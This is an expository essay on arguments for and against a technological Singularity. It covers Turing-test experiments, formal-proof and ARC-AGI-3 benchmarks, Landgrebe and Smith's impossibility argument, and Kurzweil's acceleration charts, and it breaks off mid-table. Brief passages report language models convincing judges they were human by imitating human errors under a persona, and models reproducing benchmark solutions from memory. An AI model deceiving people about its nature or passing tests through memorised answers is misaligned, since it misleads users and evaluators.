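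This is Lanier's version of the exchange, but Dennett's own statements fit it reasonably well. In a 1995 reply to the philosopher John Searle in The New York Review of Books, Dennett wrote that consciousness would remain a mystery until somebody found a "dead obvious intuition" about it and showed that it was false. Lanier's retort relies on an intuition of this kind, that something which seems to hurt really does hurt. Dennett held that a theory of the mind has to explain why most people find this intuition so hard to resist, but that the intuition need not be true.

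Neither Lanier nor Kurzweil could tell by examining a computer whether it had subjective experience. Kurzweil, whom Lanier counted among the totalists, conceded in his reply on Edge that no device could definitively detect such experience without philosophical assumptions built into it. Lanier joked that he could prove a lack of inner experience only in certain professional philosophers, though by his own account of experience he could not have proved it in them either.

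Even if Lanier is right about experience, machines might still outthink people without feeling anything. Dennett believed that people are machines, but he also rejected the forecast. In 2015, when Edge asked its contributors about machines that think, he wrote that the Singularity had the earmarks of an urban legend. He was more worried that people would hand authority to machines that do not understand what they are doing, a concern close to Lanier's complaint about credit ratings.

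### What happened when machines passed

When Lanier wrote, no program had passed a serious version of Turing's test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen describe experiments, first made public in 2025, in which language models passed one. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. If judges cannot tell a machine from a person, they will be guessing, and should mistake the machine for the person in half of the games.

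Some models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games.

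| AI system | Length of game | Judges chose the machine, with persona | Judges chose the machine, without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 5 minutes | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 5 minutes | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5 minutes | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15 minutes | 59% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 15 minutes | 56% | not tested |
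| ELIZA | 15 minutes | not applicable | 17% |

Human decline cannot explain the difference between GPT-4.5's and ELIZA's scores. The same groups of people judged both, in the same weeks and by the same rules, and the researchers assigned the machines at random. If the judges had become stupid, ELIZA should have fooled them too. Lanier could reply that years of dealing with software have made everyone easier to imitate, which would raise the score of every capable machine. If so, one might expect people who often talk to chatbots to judge worse, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of chatbot use, age or knowledge of language models. This is only weak evidence against him, because nearly everyone in the experiment had presumably spent years using computers.

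The persona is a bigger problem for anyone who treats a pass as proof of intelligence. A few lines of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model more capable. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program some sixty years older, although it could do many things ELIZA could not. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. They would then have been adjusting their behaviour to satisfy a test, much as Lanier's borrowers did.

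Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they reasoned that a player didn't know something any AI should know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Lanier had considered that a machine might pass because it had become more intelligent or because the person had become less so, but these machines passed partly by appearing less capable than they were. He was right that the test is a poor measure of intelligence, since it can understate a machine's ability as easily as overstate it.

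### Proofs that nobody has to find impressive

Mathematics has an objective measure of success, which Turing's test lacks. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write out a proof so completely that a computer can check it. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and what has already been proved. Who wrote the proof and how well it reads don't affect the result.

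Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, introduced a test of this kind in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* on 1 September 2026. The test uses conjectures from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for posing problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he thought especially interesting and difficult from 652 problems still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

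Epoch AI ran five models on the 68 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, so at least that result was not due to chance. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the total solved by anyone had reached 17 by 29 October, many of them through a mass release of proofs by OpenAI.

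Lanier's alternative explanation does not account for the models' score of two problems out of 68, which is low but real. A decline in human judgment could not have made the kernel accept a bad proof. Nobody had lowered the standard to suit the machines, because mathematicians had been failing to meet it since Erdős's lifetime. The models also could not have copied the answers, since no solution was known when Bloom chose the problems.

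A good deal still depends on people, however. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list three things a user has to trust: the kernel, the program that compares each submission with the original conjecture, and the sealed environment in which that program runs. Somebody must also confirm that the statement in Lean means what the mathematicians meant. An AI pipeline translated 18 of the 68 conjectures, and Bloom reviewed the translations. Lanier had remarked in the manifesto that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater, because a computer has a function only for people who know what it is for. The same is true of a Lean file. But once people agree on what the statement means, they can leave the judgment of the proof to the software.

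People still have to agree on whether a result is new or important, and no program checks that. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small adjustment of known methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famously difficult problem, and that experts may need time to tell such an adjustment from a significant new idea. So the kernel can certify that a machine has solved a problem people had failed to solve, but not that it did so by deep thought.

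When a machine's proof has not been formally checked, its readers have to do much more of the checking themselves. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest are argued in ordinary mathematical prose, and a tired reader can be persuaded by an argument that is fluent but faulty. Lanier feared that sort of error, though the quick withdrawals suggest that mathematicians had not yet become very credulous.

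A follower of Lanier could object that Lean is itself an example of people adapting to machines. Mathematicians rewrite their questions in a form that a computer can grade, and they may come to neglect questions that resist it, as borrowers neglect whatever the rating programs ignore. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their method covers only conjectures that can be stated with the definitions in Lean's library, or with short additions to them. The format can also count against the machine, because a model that finds an argument but runs out of money while formalizing it scores nothing. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, a result that Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes as historically significant. The argument took 18 pages in prose, but the later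 Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code because it had to prove from first principles a deep result that the prose version cited.

### Forecasts that need a judge

Lanier's objection applies more strongly to Kurzweil's forecast than to Good's, because Kurzweil uses a demanding version of Turing's test to define human-level AI. Even a harder test would measure how convincingly a machine imitates people, so longer games and expert judges would make a pass more impressive without removing the ambiguity Lanier found in it. The further claims that a machine which passes is conscious, or that a copied mind is still the same person, are about experience, and no test of ability can support them.

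Good defined his machine by what it can do, and people can measure the results of much of the work in his loop. They can test whether a new chip runs faster than the old one on the same task, or whether a new model proves conjectures that its predecessor could not. Good's full definition is harder to check because it covers every intellectual activity, including many for which nobody has anything like the Lean kernel. People would have to rely on their own impressions to decide whether a machine was a better historian or a wiser judge than any human, and Lanier's doubts are reasonable there. But the loop requires only that the machine be better at designing machines, and it could begin while people were still arguing about its other abilities.

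## Whether a human mind can be modelled

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first published in 2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that the loop of self-improvement can never begin. They think a machine would at first need people's help to build its successor, and that only a machine with human-level intelligence could persuade people to give it. This step looks weak today, since AI companies already employ thousands of people to build the next model, without a machine having to persuade them. But the weakness hardly matters if the rest of the argument is right, because the book concludes that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and that even a machine with the general abilities of a crow is out of reach.

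The argument, slightly simplified, has five premises.

1. Human-level AI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer it is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. Computers run only mathematical models, so the emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
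5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

It follows that human-level AI is impossible, and therefore that the Singularity is too. Unlike Lanier's complaint about software, this argument does not depend on the limits of programmers or the speed of computers. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to identify a false premise.

### What makes a system complex

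In everyday speech a jet engine is complex, but Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, would call it merely complicated. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A complex system, in their sense, has properties such as these:

- It evolves, so its elements and the relations among them change.
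- The interactions depend on the elements that take part in them.
- Several physical forces act in it at once, which they call force overlay.
- It does not settle into equilibrium.
- Its behaviour depends on its context.
- It has no stable phase space, which means that the set of states open to it keeps changing.

Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems. That includes the solar system, yet astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, so being complex in this sense does not by itself rule out useful prediction. Landgrebe and Smith allow for this by saying that mathematics can model complex systems partially, approximately and for limited purposes. The dispute is therefore about whether a partial model of the mind could be good enough.

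The formal part of their case concerns a statistical property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a game in which a player's money either grows by half or shrinks by 40 per cent each round, with equal probability. The average across a large crowd grows by 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds it is about 130 times the original stake, but a few extremely lucky players account for this high average. A player who wins exactly half of the rounds has about half a per cent of the stake left.

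A language model learns by reducing its average error on a set of examples. Statistical theory justifies expecting the same accuracy on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples, which roughly means the same mix of cases. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic and never provides such a fixed mix, so a model's success on past data does not guarantee that it will be accurate in the future.

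They are right about the guarantee, but a machine may do well without one. Peters's game doesn't support their case, because it is non-ergodic and yet anyone can model it exactly in a few lines of code. They acknowledge that the game is too simple to represent real complex systems. But then something other than non-ergodicity must make the brain impossible to model mathematically, and the properties listed above make modelling difficult but not obviously impossible.

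A more serious difficulty comes from their own account of people. They are materialists, who hold that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they say that it responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, which is how they define intelligence. So at least one physical object can handle a complex world even though nobody has a mathematical model of that world to give it. They need to show that no machine could do the same, whether in the brain's way or another.

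They answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can execute only mathematical models. In a loose sense, every program is a mathematical model. But a program can sort names alphabetically without modelling how a person sorts them. The premise about computers therefore supports the demand for a model of the brain only if copying the brain is the only way to match it.

### Simulating a brain from physics

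Someone who believes the brain is physical can also reply that a computer could model it by simulating its physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, such a computer could simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings that exchange energy and information with them. They claim that nobody can get this information, not that the calculation would be impossible with it. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it concerns measurement and knowledge, and is far from the kind of proof that the word "mathematical" suggests.

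They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and would not predict an open environment. That seems irrelevant, since a person's life is also a single course of events and people do not predict their environment very well either. An exact simulation of Einstein's brain, given suitable senses, would presumably be about as good at physics as Einstein.

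Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, show a similar confusion when they write that a machine can emulate a mind only partially, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. A forecaster has to predict what a particular atmosphere will do, and errors grow quickly. If a forecast's error doubled every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times as accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten days. An engineer who wants to build a machine as able as a person does not have to predict what any particular person will do. If you had slept badly last night, you might say quite different things today, but your ability would be roughly the same.

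### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he grants that people may have no method at present for modelling complex systems fully, but he denies that this shows there can never be one.

The book claims the stronger kind of impossibility. Its example is the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, because assuming that one can leads to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that the book contains no comparable proof about brains. It surveys existing methods, finds them all inadequate, and appeals to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who it says concluded that the necessary advance would never come. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's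 *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022) that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe were "not holding our breath". They may be right not to expect one soon, but, as Rapaport remarks, hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and their descendants invented it.

He also noticed that the authors' main source on complex systems contradicts them. They say they rely above all on a 2018 textbook by Stefan Thurner and two colleagues, which describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the view that they are by nature incomprehensible.

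Rapaport then asks why the model would have to be so good. Landgrebe and Smith write that inexact predictions are not good enough for a machine meant to replace people in complex tasks, and that a self-driving car needs the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. No human driver has ever met that standard, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement even if it sometimes crashed in ways no person would.

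He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how something works in great detail, from simulation, which need only produce the same results. Two programs, for example, may sort a list by different methods and end with the same list. Since people differ widely in intelligence, a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range, and he sees no reason it would need one person's brain processes to do that. He even thinks a complete model might be a handicap, because people and animals act by ignoring nearly everything around them, and an agent that attended to every detail would never act.

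This shows only that human-level AI has not been proved impossible, not that it is possible. Rapaport does not say how good a partial model has to be, and nobody else seems to know either. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The comparison is fair to the book's logic, but rockets did not exist for most of history, and an alternative route to human-level AI may not exist yet either.

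### Flight without feathers

Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977 that people could fly even though they still did not understand feathers. The example deserves more attention than he gives it, because flight involves turbulence, which Landgrebe and Smith describe as one of the simplest complex systems. They say that nobody can model turbulence well enough to compute its flows.

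Aeroplanes fly through turbulence every day, although their designers neither copy the way a bird flaps its wings nor predict every swirl of air. The designers use approximate equations, test models in wind tunnels and build the wings stronger than they expect to need. In flight, the pilot or autopilot measures what a gust has done to the aircraft and corrects for it, and this feedback can replace a great deal of prediction.

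So being unable to model how nature does something does not in general mean that we cannot build something that does it as well, though that inference might still hold for intelligence. It is fairly clear what counts as flying, and an aeroplane can do it without most of a bird's other abilities, such as landing on a twig, feeding itself or mending a wing. Landgrebe and Smith make much the same point about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2016 beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. They call this a stunning achievement but argue that its method suits only confined settings with fixed rules.

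Conversation is a better test of their position, because they consider mastery of language necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. In the first edition they said it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any conversation, taken as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he agreed that it did not understand what it was saying.

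The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), extends the argument to large language models and adds a treatment of practical intelligence, or knowing how as opposed to knowing that. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith described language models as partial models of a complex system, but conceded that they are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. This is much more than the first edition led readers to expect. A defender can still argue that the need for review is the gap they predicted. Whether that gap is permanent will only become clear from how much review the models need over time.

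### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen did not think human-level AI was impossible, but he disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made their case in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

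The complexity brake applies mainly to understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves, in a passage reproduced in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, write that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They considered the brain an extreme case because evolution had shaped each of its structures for a particular function, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. Another passage, in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), adds that the more closely scientists look at neurons, the more variation they find. Even exponential improvement in scanners might therefore bring only slow progress in understanding the brain, since each better picture would also reveal more to explain.

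Lincoln Cannon, a blogger sympathetic to the forecast, replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people do not need to understand a system to simulate it. With good enough scans, he argued, they could copy the brain as it is. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument with their own comparison with flight, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discussed. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together. They are right about simulating a particular bird, but building a machine that flies does not require simulating one, as the aeroplane shows.

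Kurzweil (2011) replied within a week in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, then disputed the idea that every structure in the brain has its own design. As he had against Lanier in 2001, he argued that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. He had since roughly doubled his estimate of the genome's useful information, to about 50 million bytes, but still concluded that the genome must specify patterns that the growing brain repeats.

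Kurzweil had made the same case in 2010 against the biologist P. Z. Myers. By his count, the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, repeats one basic module about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times. Myers, in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), agreed that the cortex consists of broad arrays of similar elements. But he objected that each neuron is also unique, and that the differences matter although the genome does not specify them. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing on The NESS (2010), noted that both men thought nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone. They disagreed about whether the genome's size reveals how complicated that design is.

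Kurzweil's calculation refutes the claim that the genome plans every circuit separately, but it does not show that the brain is easy to understand. A memory chip also repeats one simple cell billions of times, and even a perfect understanding of that cell does not reveal what the chip stores. The genome relies on living cells and their chemistry to build a brain, so a computer simulation of that process would have to include them too.

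However, Myers's point about individual differences damages the forecast less than it seems to. If much of what distinguishes one neuron from another comes from development and experience, a machine might acquire equivalent differences by learning. Neural networks do roughly this. They repeat a few kinds of component many times, and those components become different from one another in training. The people who build large language models understand the training procedure well, but they understand the resulting networks rather poorly.

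The complexity brake may therefore have slowed the study of the mind, as Allen described, without holding back AI as he expected. Neuroscientists still lack a detailed account of human thought. But he and Greaves assumed that the third route, creating an equivalent from scratch, would also remain slow, because AI programs worked only on narrow tasks and broke down outside them. That assumption has held up much less well than their account of neuroscience. The brake could still matter if trained networks stop short of human-level AI and nobody understands them well enough to say what is missing.

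### LeCun on models of the world

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, led AI research at Meta for years. Landgrebe and Smith quote his 2015 remark that apparently exponential progress in AI would probably turn out to be the first part of an S-curve. Unlike them, however, he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence and is trying to build them. He objects to language models, which in September 2026 he called "not a viable path" to that goal, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

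Yann LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, which he described in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A world model estimates what an agent cannot observe and predicts how a situation might develop, including how the agent's possible actions would change it. You use something like it when you decide not to put a full glass on a sloping table, even if you have never spilled a drink on that table.

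A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun argues that people never write down much of what they know about the physical world, because everyone learns it as a toddler, for example by dropping things. If he is right, models cannot learn it from more text. He has therefore worked on systems that learn from video and predict an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

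The weak part of this objection is that it infers what a system can learn from how it learns. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could still read the position of the pieces from the numbers inside the network, and when they altered those numbers, the moves it predicted changed to match the new position. Learning to predict a sequence can evidently lead a network to represent whatever produced the sequence. But Othello is simple and has exact rules, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the physical world a network could recover from prose.

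LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one word after another. If each word independently has one chance in a thousand of ruining the answer, a 1,000-word answer will avoid such an error about 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-word answer almost never will. The arithmetic is right, but the argument doesn't apply to a model that can go back after a mistake is found, such as one that tries again when the proof checker Lean rejects its proof.

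### A test in unfamiliar environments

Landgrebe and Smith do not accept rising test scores as evidence against their argument. They point to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored near 80 per cent. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems in February 2026 and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which drew partly on private code, leading models scored about 23 per cent when it was released, although those tasks were also longer and harder.

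They concede that flawed tests do not prove machines incapable. But they predict that machines will fail if examiners keep test material out of training, keep renewing it and protect it against optimization. They argue that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material. As evidence they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and found that the models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles became large enough. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disc. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, and many people would also make mistakes if they had to write them all out.

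ARC-AGI-3 comes much closer to the examination Landgrebe and Smith ask for. It descends from a test by the AI researcher François Chollet, whose scepticism about an intelligence explosion they describe as very much in the spirit of their own book. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the third version in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). The test puts the player into a series of abstract, turn-based environments, similar to small video games, without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. The environments involve no language and require no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system that succeeds only by long trial and error scores low.

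| Date (2026) | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March, figure revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Astra's two scores come from the same day. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, showing it the state of the game and passing on its moves. ARC Prize runs every company's models on its Standard harness and uses those scores to compare them. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its maker's own features for managing the growing record of a game. These features matter because a model that loses track of what it has tried will waste moves trying it again.

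The 62.7 per cent score is the right one for comparing Astra with Opus 5, or September with March. But people take the test with their own memories, so someone asking what a machine can do has no reason to ignore the higher score, provided that nobody tailored the features to these games. It is still a fair concern that companies had six months to practise on similar games, even though ARC Prize kept the scored environments private.

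Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss these results in their October 2026 paper, and the results fit their prediction badly. A system that could not cope with anything absent from its training should have kept scoring close to zero. They could reply, correctly, that each environment is a computer program with fixed rules and therefore a logic system in their sense. That would reasonably defend their claim about open-ended environments such as a household or a battlefield, but they would have to give up their broader claim about unfamiliar sequences.

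LeCun's objection holds up somewhat better. To do well on ARC-AGI-3, a player has to learn how an unfamiliar world behaves and use that knowledge to plan, which he says language models cannot do. Astra's scores suggest that systems built around such models can do it when the world is a grid with a few rules and nothing changes between moves. The test does not require judgments about the physical world, such as whether a glass will slide off a table.

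## Objections to the charts of accelerating progress

Someone who grants that a machine could match the human mind may still doubt that it will happen soon. Kurzweil expects it soon partly because he thinks computers continue an acceleration that began with life. To show this, he drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005).

Each point on the chart is an event, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and Kurzweil puts the next event, complex cells, two billion years later. The personal computer came about 30 years before his book and 14 years before the World Wide Web. The other points lie fairly close to a straight line between these two.

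Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. Kurzweil could hardly have used ordinary axes, because on one 40 centimetres long, everything since the first farms would fit into the last thousandth of a millimetre.

The slope of the line means that the wait after each event is about the same fraction of the time from that event to the present. For both the origin of life and the personal computer, that fraction is roughly half. If it were exactly half, an event 1,024 years ago would have a successor 512 years ago, another 256 years ago, and so on. The tenth successor would come one year ago and the twentieth about nine hours ago. Infinitely many events would happen before the present, so the growth is hyperbolic rather than exponential.

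Kurzweil instead reads the line as evidence that biological evolution led smoothly into technology and that both have always accelerated. He expects the acceleration to continue until the Singularity, around 2045.

### A line that always ends now

The last point on Kurzweil's chart was about 30 years in the past. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended the trend line to the previous month and found that major inventions should already have been arriving about once a week. Drum, then 46, believed the forecast but asked why the Singularity was still 40 years away.

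Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, turned the joke into an objection. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argues that a chart of this kind points to the present whenever somebody draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had made one in 1800, it would have put the Singularity in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument survives him.)

This can be checked with data from Modis, who collected lists of milestones in the history of the universe and grouped them into 28 clusters, dated in years before 2000. The table covers the last seven clusters that have a successor. It gives the wait for the next cluster as a share of the time from the earlier one to the present, first for a chart drawn in 2000 and then for one drawn in 1800. Roughly equal shares produce a straight line on the chart.

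| Milestone | Years until the next | Share, seen from 2000 | Share, seen from 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
| Democracy, city states | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 316 | 59% | 93% |
| Industrial revolution | 123 | 55% | – |
| Modern physics, electricity | 50 | 50% | – |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 90% | – |

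The two charts would look much alike, including the high last value. Older milestones would hardly move, because 200 years make no visible difference to an event a million years ago. Kelly is therefore right that the chart cannot show whether the Singularity is near. But his claim that any chart with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity at time zero is too strong. If a major event had happened every hundred years, the line would be horizontal, so the slope does show that the listed events become more frequent.

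Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that the line should not be extended into the future and called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show future dates. He wrote that the chart's only purpose was to show that there had been acceleration. Forecasting, he said, calls for an ordinary time axis, which he had used elsewhere in the book to chart how long inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use. It also calls for checking that the trend will not run into a limit. This reply is sensible, but it means that the chart, though titled "Countdown to Singularity", cannot be used to predict the Singularity.

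### Who chooses the events

Even the past acceleration may be partly an illusion. Myers, who also disputed Kurzweil's account of the brain, objected that Kurzweil had chosen events to fit his trend line, grouping old developments into single events and splitting recent ones into several. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that people's memories and history books may simply give a short recent period about as much space as a much longer earlier one.

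Suppose equally important things happen every year, and a historian lists ten events from the last century, ten from the nine centuries before it, and ten from the nine millennia before those. The average gaps between listed events are 10, 90 and 900 years. On Kurzweil's axes, these gaps form an almost perfectly straight line, although nothing has accelerated.

Some of Kurzweil's choices do look like this. The telephone, electricity and radio share one point on his chart, while the computer and the personal computer have one each. Between the dinosaurs and the Stone Age, he follows human ancestry through ever smaller groups: mammals, primates, the superfamily of apes, the family that includes people, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens*, and the subspecies *Homo sapiens sapiens*. A smaller group cannot be older than the larger one that contains it. A biologist who traced the house cat in the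 same way, through mammals, carnivores, the cat family and the genus *Felis*, would also find a series of events approaching the present, but few people would conclude from it that evolution was about to culminate in the house cat.

Kurzweil responds that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He plotted fifteen lists of key events together, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they formed a thicker version of the same line.

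Modis had published the lists in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) and in a second article a year later, and he was displeased to see them reused. In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), he explains that he supplied the dates for one list himself and that another consisted of his own guesses. Both relied heavily on the other lists. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class. The fifteenth list was the average of thirteen others. Only Sagan's list had come with dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. Most of the rest covered shorter periods, in which specialists naturally found many milestones.

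Fifteen independent lists would be better evidence, but they still couldn't rule out Schmidhuber's explanation. Their authors all lived at about the same time and knew far more about recent centuries than about distant ones. Agreement among the lists shows that the pattern is not one man's whim, but a shared bias would also produce agreement.

In an afterthought to his analysis in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) concedes that fading memory alone could explain the pattern of acceleration. He recalls a woman who told him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the Internet, and he wonders whether people in a thousand years will know what either was.

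Better memory of recent events can't explain all of the apparent acceleration, however. Rocks record about two billion years in which life seems to have consisted only of simple cells, and historians' bias can't account for the absence of animals. Nor have we forgotten Stone Age inventions as advanced as the telephone. Change has almost certainly sped up over these very long periods, but the lists can't establish the pace or smoothness of the acceleration, both of which a forecast needs.

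### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that several trends were reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and, soon after, explosive. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend comes from the scale of the graph.

The "knee" of an exponential curve, where it seems to bend upward, depends on how the chart is drawn. Kurzweil claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and at that pace it grows tenfold in 33 years (3.32 doublings). If the chart is just tall enough to hold the curve, and the curve looks flat while it stays in the bottom tenth, the knee appears 33 years before the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. The knee comes in 2012 on a chart that ends in 2045, in 1972 on one that ends in 2005, and in 1872 on one that ends in 1905. The last of these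 is a year before the date at which Huebner thinks innovation peaked. Modis demonstrated the same effect by drawing one exponential on four vertical scales, which moved the knee from time 70 to time 7.

Kurzweil conceded Kelly's mathematical point but defended the idea of a knee in another way. He noted that when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth from 10 million to 20 million changed the world, although the percentage was the same. He is right that the same doubling can matter much more at one level than at another. But the knee is then a threshold in human affairs, and one has to know something about networks and their users to place it, because the shape of the curve doesn't show where it is.

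### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

Modis's main objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. He expects growth to follow the logistic curve, or S-curve, whose equation is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

Here X is the amount at time t, M is the ceiling, t₀ is the moment when X reaches half the ceiling, and α sets the steepness. The equation follows from assuming that the rate of growth is proportional both to the amount already reached and to the share of the ceiling that remains: dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M). The number of rabbits in a fenced field grows roughly this way, slowly at first because there are few rabbits to breed and slowly again at the end because there is little grass left.

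While X is small, the share that remains is close to 1, and the curve is almost exponential. It falls below the corresponding exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1 per cent below the exponential at 1 per cent of the ceiling and 10 per cent below at 10 per cent. The table compares an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every decade with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 1,000.

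| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
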